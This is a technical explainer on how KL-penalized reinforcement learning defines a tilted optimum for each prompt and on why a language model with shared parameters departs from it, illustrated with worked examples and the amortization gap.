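# How parameter sharing makes an RL-trained language model depart from the exact tilted posterior

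## The exact optimum for a single prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability based on the text so far, and multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of human writing. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes how the model learns from this writing to summarize documents and write code, but also to repeat falsehoods and insults. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to change these behaviors afterwards. The model produces responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring responses more probable. Many versions add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage.

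With the penalty in place, the exact optimum for each prompt is the earlier model's distribution over responses multiplied by an exponential of the score. Trained models do not match this distribution exactly, partly because they use the same weights for every prompt.

### The objective

A prompt x is the text the model receives, and a response y is the complete text it returns. The policy, written π(y|x), is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The reference model π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standard training pipeline, in which the reference model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training to imitate given responses.

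The reward r(x,y) is a number that grades a response. In training from human feedback, it comes from a second network fitted to people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In mathematics or programming, it often comes from a verifier, a program that accepts a response (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0).

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

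KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

KL(p ‖ q) is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under p to its probability under q, averaged over responses drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ.

For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

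The dot stands for "all responses", so π(·|x) is the policy's whole distribution at prompt x. The coefficient β sets the penalty, in units of reward, for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training with verifiable rewards, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.001 as common. These values mean little without the scale of the reward, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the solution unchanged.

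Without the KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or split it in any way among several that tie for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

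### Solving for one prompt

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Put both parts of the objective under one sum:

J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J_x(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

This already looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the inner denominator do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

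Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now π* is a proper distribution, and substituting it gives

J_x(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. The second term is at most zero and equals zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. It is called the tilted optimum, or tilted posterior, because it is the reference distribution reweighted toward higher reward.

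*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) proves the result this way, assuming bounded rewards, a positive β, and a policy that stays within the responses the reference model can produce. The last condition rules out no possible optimum, because a policy that puts any probability outside that set has infinite KL divergence from the reference, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. A response with reference probability zero therefore keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

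One can also find π* by setting derivatives to zero, as Fan (2026) does in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. The rewriting is more useful here because it puts a figure on every policy and not only on the best one. Any policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). (This is a different divergence from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from the reference model.)

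### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a verifier rejects the first and accepts the other two, and β is 0.5. An accepted response gets the factor exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), about 7.389.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Factor exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.240 |
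| B | 0.2 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.507 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.253 |

The products add up to Z = 2.917, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.76, and the divergence from the reference is about 0.45. The objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.535, which matches β log Z.

Other policies do worse. Always answering B earns the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is log 5, about 1.61, so its objective is 0.195, lower than the 0.3 for the unchanged reference model. Another policy keeps A at 0.24 and splits the rest evenly, with 0.38 each for B and C. Its average reward is 0.76, the same as the optimum's, but its objective is only 0.513 because the even split is further from the reference.

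### Odds between equally rewarded responses

In the reference model B is twice as probable as C, and at the optimum it still is. Both were multiplied by 7.389 and divided by the same Z. GX-Chen and colleagues state the general rule for any two responses to the same prompt:

log [π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero, and their odds at the optimum are the same as under the reference model. This holds for every positive β, whether both responses are accepted or both are rejected.

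When the rewards differ, β determines how far the odds move. The reference model gives A seven times the probability of C, but C's reward is one unit higher. The two become equally likely at β = 1/log 7, about 0.514. The example's β of 0.5 is just below that, so C ends up slightly more likely than A. At β = 0.04, the probability of A drops to about 3 in 100 billion, while B and C have probabilities of two thirds and one third. At β = 0.001, GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a reward difference of only 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

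With a verifier, the optimum moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones without changing the proportions within each group. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the optimum as a filter. As β goes to zero, it becomes the reference model conditioned on acceptance, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding every rejected response.

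At the optimum, correct responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, count this in favor of reinforcement learning. The method they compare it with trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, and it can widen existing gaps between correct responses even at its own optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the same property a defect, because a rare correct response never gains on a common one, whatever the value of β. Both groups agree on the mathematics, which implies that whether the result is diverse depends on the reference model.

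The property is convenient for measuring departures because one can check it without computing Z or knowing β. If training has changed the odds between two equally rewarded responses, the policy is not at the tilted optimum.

### Why Korbak and colleagues call this Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule updates a prior, the probabilities held before seeing some evidence, into a posterior, the probabilities held after seeing it. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same structure, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, and π* as the posterior.

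To make this more than a resemblance, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable for "optimality" and define the probability of a yes, given a text, as the exponential of the text's reward. Their derivation treats whole texts without separate prompts and sets β to 1, but it extends directly to one prompt and any β. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward meets this condition, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting every reward for a prompt by the same constant leaves the optimum unchanged.

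If we subtract 1 from each reward in the worked example, B and C produce a yes with certainty, and A produces one with probability exp(−2), about 0.135. The overall probability of a yes is 0.7 × 0.135 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.395. Given a yes, the probability that the response was A is 0.095/0.395, or 0.24, as before.

The training objective has a place in this picture too. Write O for a yes. For any policy π,

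log P(O|x) = log Σ_y π(y|x) [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π(y|x)] ≥ Σ_y π(y|x) log [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π(y|x)]

The inequality is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the objective divided by β, J_x(π)/β, and is therefore a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. The gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*). Maximizing the bound is variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is hard to work with by finding the closest member of a family of simpler distributions.

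The word "Bayesian" applies only loosely here, because nobody observes the optimality variable and exp(r/β) is a likelihood only by definition, with β setting the strength of the supposed evidence. Fan more cautiously calls this a generalized Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood", but the algebra is the same under either name.

In the Bayesian reading, Korbak and colleagues separate modeling, which defines the target posterior, from inference, which approximates it. Either can fail without the other. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to aim at the same kind of posterior without changing the language model's weights. It runs many attempts in parallel, drops those that look unpromising and duplicates the rest. Parameter sharing affects inference, so the trained network may miss the posterior even if the posterior is well defined and the reward is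 exactly what the developer intended. Korbak and colleagues allow for this, noting that the posterior may lie outside the distributions a parametric model can represent.

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and fits the model to a fixed set of responses by minimizing KL(data ‖ π). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), where the policy comes first, so the average is over the model's own responses. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) develops this contrast.

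### From one prompt to many

Developers train on many prompts at once. If prompt x turns up with frequency p(x), the full objective is a weighted sum of the objectives for single prompts:

J(π) = Σ_x p(x) J_x(π) = Σ_x p(x) [ β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)) ]

If the policy can take any distribution at each prompt, independently of the others, then every KL term can be zero at once, and maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. The optimum at a prompt x then doesn't depend on the prompt frequencies, provided they are above zero, or on anything about the other prompts, since the formula for π*(·|x) contains only the reference probabilities and rewards at x. For example, reversing the reward on every chemistry question would not change the optimum for a history question.

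Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume "a general non-parametric policy class" in their derivation and conclude that the formula holds for all prompts in the training set. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) call such a policy tabular, because it could be written as a table with a separate entry for each prompt-response pair. They call the assumption idealized. A real language model is far from meeting it, because it has many fewer parameters than there are such pairs and uses the same network for all prompts.

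The per-prompt solution thus assumes that the policy can be chosen independently for each prompt. Without this assumption, the identity for J(π) still holds, but there may be no single setting of the weights that brings every KL term to zero, and a step that shrinks one term may enlarge another.

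## What counts as a departure, and which departures have other causes

A departure is a difference between the policy that training produces and the tilted optimum. The objective defines that optimum only for prompts that occur in training, so it provides no baseline for measuring departures on other prompts.

### Trained and untrained prompts

The objective specifies a tilted optimum for each trained prompt, which the model can match or depart from. It specifies none for an untrained prompt x, because the frequency p(x) is zero and the prompt's term drops out of the objective.

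Like the reward, the KL penalty applies only to the training prompts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) both write the penalty as an average over the same prompts as the reward, so a policy's answers to untrained prompts don't affect the training objective.

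Anyone who extends the per-prompt picture to untrained prompts therefore has to choose among three predictions:

- **No change.** The model answers as the reference model would. In Bayesian terms, no evidence has arrived about this prompt, so the posterior equals the prior.
- **A tilt by the would-be reward.** The model moves to the tilted optimum for the reward that the developer would have given there. This treats the training prompts as a sample from a larger population. It also needs a reward that makes sense on the new prompt: an arithmetic verifier can grade an unseen sum but not a poem.
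- **No prediction.** All distributions at the prompt tie, and the theory is silent about which one the model will have.

Suppose the model never trained on the prompt in the worked example, whose three responses have reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After training on other prompts, the model gives these responses probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This result contradicts both "no change" and the would-be tilt, which requires 0.240, 0.507 and 0.253. If the theory makes no prediction for this prompt, the result doesn't contradict it and only shows that the per-prompt picture is incomplete. If the model had instead given 0.240, 0.507 and 0.253, the result would have refuted "no change" and confirmed the would-be tilt.

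Only "no prediction" follows from the objective. The other two are hypotheses about how training generalizes, and anyone who uses the tilted posterior to describe the whole model has to defend one of them. When training on a few prompts changes behavior on many others, the dispute is partly about which prediction was being made.

On trained prompts the target is clear, but a departure from it can have several causes. The causes below can all occur even in a policy trained on a single prompt, where no other prompt shares the parameters.

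### Unfinished and noisy training

Gradient training approaches an optimum gradually. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies policies with a free score for each response, which the softmax function exponentiates and rescales into probabilities. With exact gradients and no regularization, the shortfall in reward shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. With an entropy bonus, which favors spread-out distributions, convergence is exponentially fast. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed term, β log π_ref, added to the reward. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the exponential result to scores that are linear in fixed features, if those features can represent the values that training needs. Neither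 result covers a large language model trained on samples.

Stopping training early does not by itself change the odds between equally rewarded responses. Li and colleagues ran an idealized update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(0.05r) at every step and then renormalizes. After 400 steps the total factor is exp(20r), which gives exactly the tilted optimum for β = 0.05. Stopping this update earlier would give the optimum for a larger β, such as β = 0.1 at 200 steps.

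Ordinary training also has to find the rewarded responses by sampling. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing an exact movie quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% probability of producing it, learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, but Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. With a plain reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted optimum would raise a response's probability from 0.5% to 99%.

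Reward noise can move a policy even when the reference model is already optimal. If rewards are random numbers unrelated to the responses, every response has the same expected reward, so the optimum for any positive β is the reference model. Clay and colleagues trained models on such rewards and report that a broad set of prompts made outputs more random and degraded capabilities, while a narrow set could improve performance in its own domain. This dependence on the prompt set suggests that parameter sharing may contribute, but the experiments do not separate its effects from those of chance on each prompt.

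### A weak, absent or miscalculated penalty

Many recent training recipes weaken or drop the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in training with verifiers, lists several and warns that loosening the penalty often destabilizes training.

With a verifier and β = 0, all policies that give only accepted responses are equally optimal, so there is no single target to depart from. The starting point and the update rule then determine where training ends.

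A tiny positive β selects one target, but the selection is fragile if the model cannot represent that target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) compares two imperfect policies on a prompt with five responses, three of them acceptable. One policy gives an acceptable response 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the acceptable responses. The other gives an acceptable response 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. In this example, the concentrated policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

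A strong penalty can preserve variety, but sometimes performance is much worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model. With β at 0.3, a diversity score on one task was 0.931, close to its initial 0.91. On another task, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers was correct was 21% with the same β, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses earlier correct solutions.

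Even with a sensible β, the training program may compute the wrong gradient for the penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the weights changes both the log-ratio for each response and how often the policy produces it. Many programs estimate the divergence from samples and differentiate the estimate, which leaves out the change in frequencies.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences. If the estimate is simply log(π/π_ref), its gradient averages to zero, so in effect there is no penalty at all. A popular estimate with less noise, π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. Training then heads for a different optimum:

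π_rev(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example with β = 0.5, this gives 0.289, 0.474 and 0.237, not far from the tilted optimum. With β = 0.04 the difference is enormous. The rejected response A keeps a probability of 2.8%, compared with 3 in 100 billion at the tilted optimum.

Tang and Munos confirmed this on a single small distribution by measuring KL(π ‖ π*) during training. With correct gradients, the KL fell to a floor, which was lower when they drew more samples. The swapped version leveled off at a higher error and converged to π_rev.

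The swapped version is the one in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Shah and colleagues examined four ways of implementing the penalty and found that only one, subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, gives the right gradient on average. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, correct gradients led to better results, and two of the three incorrect methods destabilized training or made it collapse.

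Both π* and π_rev keep B twice as likely as C. The swapped penalty therefore does not explain a change in the odds between equally rewarded responses, at least when each response is a single choice. (Programs usually apply the penalty token by token, and Tang and Munos note that the result is then not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.)

### How the likelier response gains

Those odds can still change without any sharing, because of how softmax policy gradient works. Take N equally frequent prompts, no KL penalty, and a separate free score for every response to every prompt. Define the pass rate V at prompt x as the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's response:

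V = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

Raising the score of response y changes V at the rate π(y|x)(r(x,y) − V). Gradient ascent moves each score in proportion to this quantity, divided by N because each prompt makes up 1/N of the objective. The log-odds of two responses equal the difference between their scores, so for two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂,

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (1/N)(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

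Both responses beat the average reward by the same amount, 1 − V. But the policy produces the likelier one more often, so training reinforces it more often, and its lead grows.

In the worked example B starts at 0.2, C at 0.1 and V at 0.3. With one prompt, the log-odds grow at a rate of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per unit of training time. With 64 prompts the rate is 0.0011. The drift feeds on itself, and solving the equations for this example gives the following odds as the pass rate rises:

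| Pass rate V | Odds of B to C under policy gradient | Odds at the tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.76 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 5.1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 14.2 | 2 |

The number of prompts affects how long this takes but not the odds reached at each pass rate. So a policy with no shared parameters can end up far from the tilted optimum even when its verifier results are near-perfect.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for unequal rewards, in which 1 − V becomes each response's reward minus the average. Their conclusion that collapse onto a few responses is inevitable, and that KL regularization merely opposes it, is too strong if β is positive and training runs to convergence. The penalty changes the effective reward to r − β log(π/π_ref), which has the same value for every response at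 the tilted optimum, so the drift stops there. At the start of training, though, π equals π_ref and the penalty is zero, so the odds first move apart and return only later. If β is very small or training stops too soon, they may not return.

The formula describes idealized gradient steps. Adam, the optimizer that Li and colleagues used in most of their experiments, rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. They report that with Adam, a response that starts out less likely can overtake an equally rewarded one. The drift in the formula cannot cause this. Step size also affected the results for their policy without parameter sharing.

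### When lost diversity is the optimum

Trained models often give less varied answers than their reference models, and this can happen even when they match their target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with weak regularization, the target itself is often concentrated on a few responses. In one of their simulations, two groups of good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and each lower-reward response is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as each higher-reward one. The target favors the higher-reward responses once β falls below about 0.132. At β = 0.01, it makes each of them about 10 billion times as likely as a lower-reward response. A model that has stopped producing the lower-reward group at that setting has matched its target, so the loss is not a failure of optimization.

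One remedy, used by GX-Chen and colleagues, is to change the target by raising the rewards of good but rare responses just enough to offset their lower probability under the reference model. In the worked example, adding 0.5 × log 2 (about 0.35) to C's reward would make B and C equally likely at the optimum.

Their argument doesn't cover every collapse. In another experiment, they asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer a reward of 1. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model already favored. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between 1 and 2, so a run that ends with only 2s cannot have reached it, and a run that ends with only 1s has reached it only if the reference model hardly ever answered 2. The drift toward likelier responses,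 combined with sampling noise, is a more natural explanation than a concentrated target.

Averaging over prompts can also create a false departure. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts some bad answers. On one prompt the reference model passes 90% of the time, and a tenth of its accepted answers are bad. On another it passes 10% of the time, and half of its accepted answers are bad. Pooled over both prompts, 14% of accepted answers are bad. If tilting raises both pass rates to nearly 100%, the pooled figure rises to 30%, even though the odds among accepted answers haven't changed on either prompt. Li and colleagues found such a shift in their setup, so they compute the share of accepted answers that are bad for each prompt before averaging.

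### Isolating the effect of sharing

Comparing the trained model with a per-prompt control isolates the effect of parameter sharing better than measuring the model's distance from the tilted optimum, which has many other causes. The control is a policy with separate parameters for each prompt but the same starting distribution, rewards, optimizer and number of steps. Early stopping, a weak penalty, a wrong KL gradient and the likelier-response drift can all still occur in the control, so the part of the departure that disappears there is due to sharing.

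The control should also keep the same architecture. Replacing a neural network with a table of probabilities removes the sharing but changes how each prompt's own updates work, so Li and colleagues also gave every prompt its own copy of the network. The training program must not link these copies. If it limits the size of the combined gradient, for example, a large update on one prompt shrinks the updates on all the others.

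In such a control, training at a prompt depends only on the starting model and the rewards at that prompt. If a model is too large to copy thousands of times, researchers could instead hold one prompt's rewards fixed, change the rewards on the other prompts, and check whether behavior at the first prompt changes by more than it does between repeated runs. An untrained prompt's copy would receive no reward updates and would stay at the reference model, so any change that reward training on other prompts causes at that prompt comes through shared parameters.

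## The amortization gap: one network for many optima

Sampling from the tilted optimum is an inference problem that one can solve separately for each prompt. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) analyzes one such method, soft best-of-N, which draws N responses from the unchanged reference model, scores each with the reward r, and returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, the distribution of the returned response approaches the tilted optimum. Other prompts don't affect the result, but each answer requires generating N responses and evaluating the reward N times.

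Amortized inference replaces these separate calculations with one network, trained on many inputs, that outputs an approximate posterior for any input in a single pass. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning in these terms, with developers doing the computation for inference during training so that they need not repeat it for every input. A language model trained with reinforcement learning is an amortized sampler, because a single set of weights maps every prompt to a distribution over responses. The shared network may fit each input worse than a separate calculation would, and this difference is called the amortization gap.

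### Origin in variational autoencoders

The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data such as images. A decoder turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image x. An encoder takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior over the codes that could have produced it, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each number in the code. Training maximizes a lower bound on log p(x), just as J_x(π)/β is a lower bound on the log-probability of a "yes" in the Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning.

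Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided the shortfall of this bound into two parts. Write L for the bound, q for the encoder's Gaussian, and q* for the best Gaussian for that one image:

approximation gap = log p(x) − L[q*]

amortization gap = L[q*] − L[q]

The approximation gap is the loss from using a Gaussian at all. The amortization gap is the further loss from taking the encoder's Gaussian instead of fitting one to each image.

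Cremer and colleagues measured both by training autoencoders and then optimizing the mean and variance separately for each of 1,000 images (100 for the hardest dataset). The results below are in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified color photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

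Amortization caused about half of the loss on digits and 72% on photographs. At the time, researchers were putting much of their effort into more flexible replacements for the Gaussian. Cremer and colleagues found that these replacements also reduced the amortization gap, because their extra parameters gave the encoder more capacity.

### Policy networks as amortized optimizers

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with simulated robots. The policy network receives the robot's current state and outputs a Gaussian over actions. With a KL or entropy penalty, each state has its own best Gaussian, and one network has to approximate them all.

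For one state of Hopper, a one-legged robot, Marino and colleagues plotted the objective against two components of the average action. The network's choice was far from the best point, but the loss in the objective was fairly small. They also estimated the gap at 100 states by starting from the network's Gaussian and improving it directly with 100 steps of gradient ascent. These gaps were small too, and barely affected the performance of finished policies. They argue that the gaps matter more during training, when a badly placed Gaussian keeps the robot from trying the best actions.

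To reduce the gap, they used a network that refines its Gaussian over several steps, with the gradient of the objective as feedback. It matched or beat the ordinary network in every environment. Much of the benefit seems to come from finding several good actions for the same state, so the improvement does not measure the amortization gap alone. The gap estimates also rely on learned predictions of future reward, which may be biased.

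The point about exploration also applies to language models. If training on other prompts has made a response rare, the model will seldom sample it, even at a prompt where that response would receive the full reward.

### The gap for a language model

A Gaussian often cannot match the true posterior, even for a single input. A language model has far less trouble with a single prompt, because its next-token probabilities can approximate almost any distribution over responses. If we treat the separate fits as exact, the approximation gap is zero and each fit is the tilted optimum. The identity for J(π) then gives the amortization gap:

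G(π) = β Σ_x p(x) KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

In a real training run, G also includes losses that a per-prompt control would share, such as those from early stopping.

One can divide G further by asking why the network misses the optima. Suppose a developer cares about a large population of prompts but trains on a sample of them. Let θ_pop be the weights with the smallest G on the population, θ_sample the weights with the smallest G on the sample, and θ_end the weights at the end of training. Measuring every G below on the population,

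G(θ_end) = G(θ_pop) + [G(θ_sample) − G(θ_pop)] + [G(θ_end) − G(θ_sample)]

G(θ_pop) is the loss from what the architecture cannot represent, and training cannot remove it. The difference between G(θ_sample) and G(θ_pop) is the loss from having a limited set of prompts. Many settings of the weights may do equally well on the sample but behave differently on other prompts, so this difference depends on the choice of θ_sample. The last bracket is the loss from training failing to find the best fit to the sample. It can be negative, because a model that stops short of that fit sometimes does better on other prompts.

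This division needs a reward for every prompt in the population, so the target on an untrained prompt is the reference model tilted by the reward that responses would have received. A developer who wants no change on some untrained prompts can assign equal rewards to all responses to a given prompt, which makes the reference model the target.

### Two prompts with one shared logit

A small example isolates the loss from limited representation. Two equally frequent prompts have the same two possible responses, the reference model gives each response probability 0.5, and β is 0.5. Response 1 earns a reward of 1 on prompt 1 and 0 on prompt 2, and the rewards for response 2 are the reverse. If each prompt has its own parameters, its rewarded response has probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or about 0.881.

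Now the policy has a single parameter for both prompts, a logit w, which is a score that the softmax turns into a probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−w)) for response 1. The average reward is s/2 + (1 − s)/2, which equals 0.5 for every s. Only the penalty depends on s, so the objective is highest at s = 0.5, where the policy matches the reference model. The objective there is 0.5, compared with β log Z = 0.717 for the separate optima, so the gap is 0.217.

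If prompt 1 is three times as frequent as prompt 2, the average reward is 0.75 for response 1 and 0.25 for response 2. The best shared policy gives response 1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/0.5)), or 0.731, at both prompts.

| | Separate optima | Shared, equal weights | Shared, weights 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of response 1 at prompt 1 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Probability of response 1 at prompt 2 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
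| Objective at prompt 1 | 0.717 | 0.5 | 0.676 |
| Objective at prompt 2 | 0.717 | 0.5 | 0.213 |
| Gap, averaged over prompts | 0 | 0.217 | 0.157 |

With unequal weights, the trained model does worse on prompt 2 than the reference model, which scores 0.5 there. The average gap is still smaller than with equal weights, so a low average gap doesn't rule out a large loss on rare prompts.

The same calculation works for any number of prompts and responses. If the policy must use one distribution q(y) everywhere, the objective is

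J(q) = Σ_y q(y) [ r̄(y) + β Σ_x p(x) log π_ref(y|x) − β log q(y) ]

where r̄(y) = Σ_x p(x) r(x,y) is the average reward of response y. The algebra for a single prompt then gives

q*(y) ∝ exp(Σ_x p(x) log π_ref(y|x)) × exp(r̄(y)/β)

The first factor is a weighted geometric mean of the reference probabilities. If the reference model has the same response distribution for every prompt, this mean equals that distribution. A fully shared response distribution is therefore tilted by the average reward, with each prompt weighted by its frequency.

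*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) derives the general rule for encoders that receive only part of their input. Cases that differ only in the missing part must share a posterior, and the best shared posterior is the normalized geometric mean of the correct ones. An outcome that is very improbable under one of the correct posteriors stays improbable in the mean, even if the others favor it.

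This kind of compromise can reduce diversity among equally rewarded responses, even when training reaches the best policy available. Suppose the reference model is uniform over responses A, B and C for two equally frequent prompts. The first prompt's verifier accepts A and B, and the second's accepts B and C. The average rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so with β = 0.5 the shared optimum gives the responses probabilities of 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. On the first prompt, A and B should be equally likely, but B is 2.7 times as likely as A. At β = 0.04, B is about 270,000 times as likely.

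Bayer and colleagues point out that a larger network would not help in their setting, because the encoder never receives the information that distinguishes the cases. A language model receives the whole prompt, so its answers to different prompts never constrain each other as completely as in these examples.

### One bias vector for every prompt

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, study a real policy with partial sharing. They keep the model's weights fixed and learn one number for each token in the vocabulary. They add these same numbers to the model's logits at every step of every response, so the correction doesn't depend on the prompt, although the model still answers different prompts differently.

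The exact correction depends on the context h, meaning the prompt and the text written so far. Let Z(h,v) be the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference model might continue after adding token v. To sample from the tilted optimum, one adds log Z(h,v) to the reference model's logit for v. A single vector δ does the same job exactly if

log Z(h,v) = δ(v) + c(h)

for every context and token. The term c(h) raises all logits equally and cancels in the softmax. The condition requires each token to have the same advantage over every other token in all contexts. This is plausible for a marker that ends the response, but not for the digit that completes a sum.

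Suppose the condition fails by at most ε in each context, measured as a Euclidean distance over the whole vocabulary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence between the biased model and the tilted optimum is then at most Tε²/4 for responses of T tokens. The gap G is therefore at most βTε²/4. For rewards between 0 and 1, they also derive a guaranteed improvement in average reward over the reference model:

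improvement ≥ V₀ (1 − exp(−1/β)) − ε √(T/8)

Here V₀ is the variance of the reward under the reference model, averaged over prompts. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so for responses of 1,024 tokens the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.022. That is a strict requirement for a vector with roughly 128,000 entries. The bound is more useful for showing what the gap depends on than for certifying a particular vector.

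The bias vector raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. When Cohen and colleagues rewarded short answers instead, the average length fell from 941 to 864 tokens. Conventional reinforcement learning, which trained about ten million parameters, cut it to 466 and produced larger gains in accuracy. The vector trained for accuracy mostly favored tokens for mathematical formatting, opening a solution and stopping. These tokens help on many problems, whereas a correction needed for only one problem has little effect on the average across problems.

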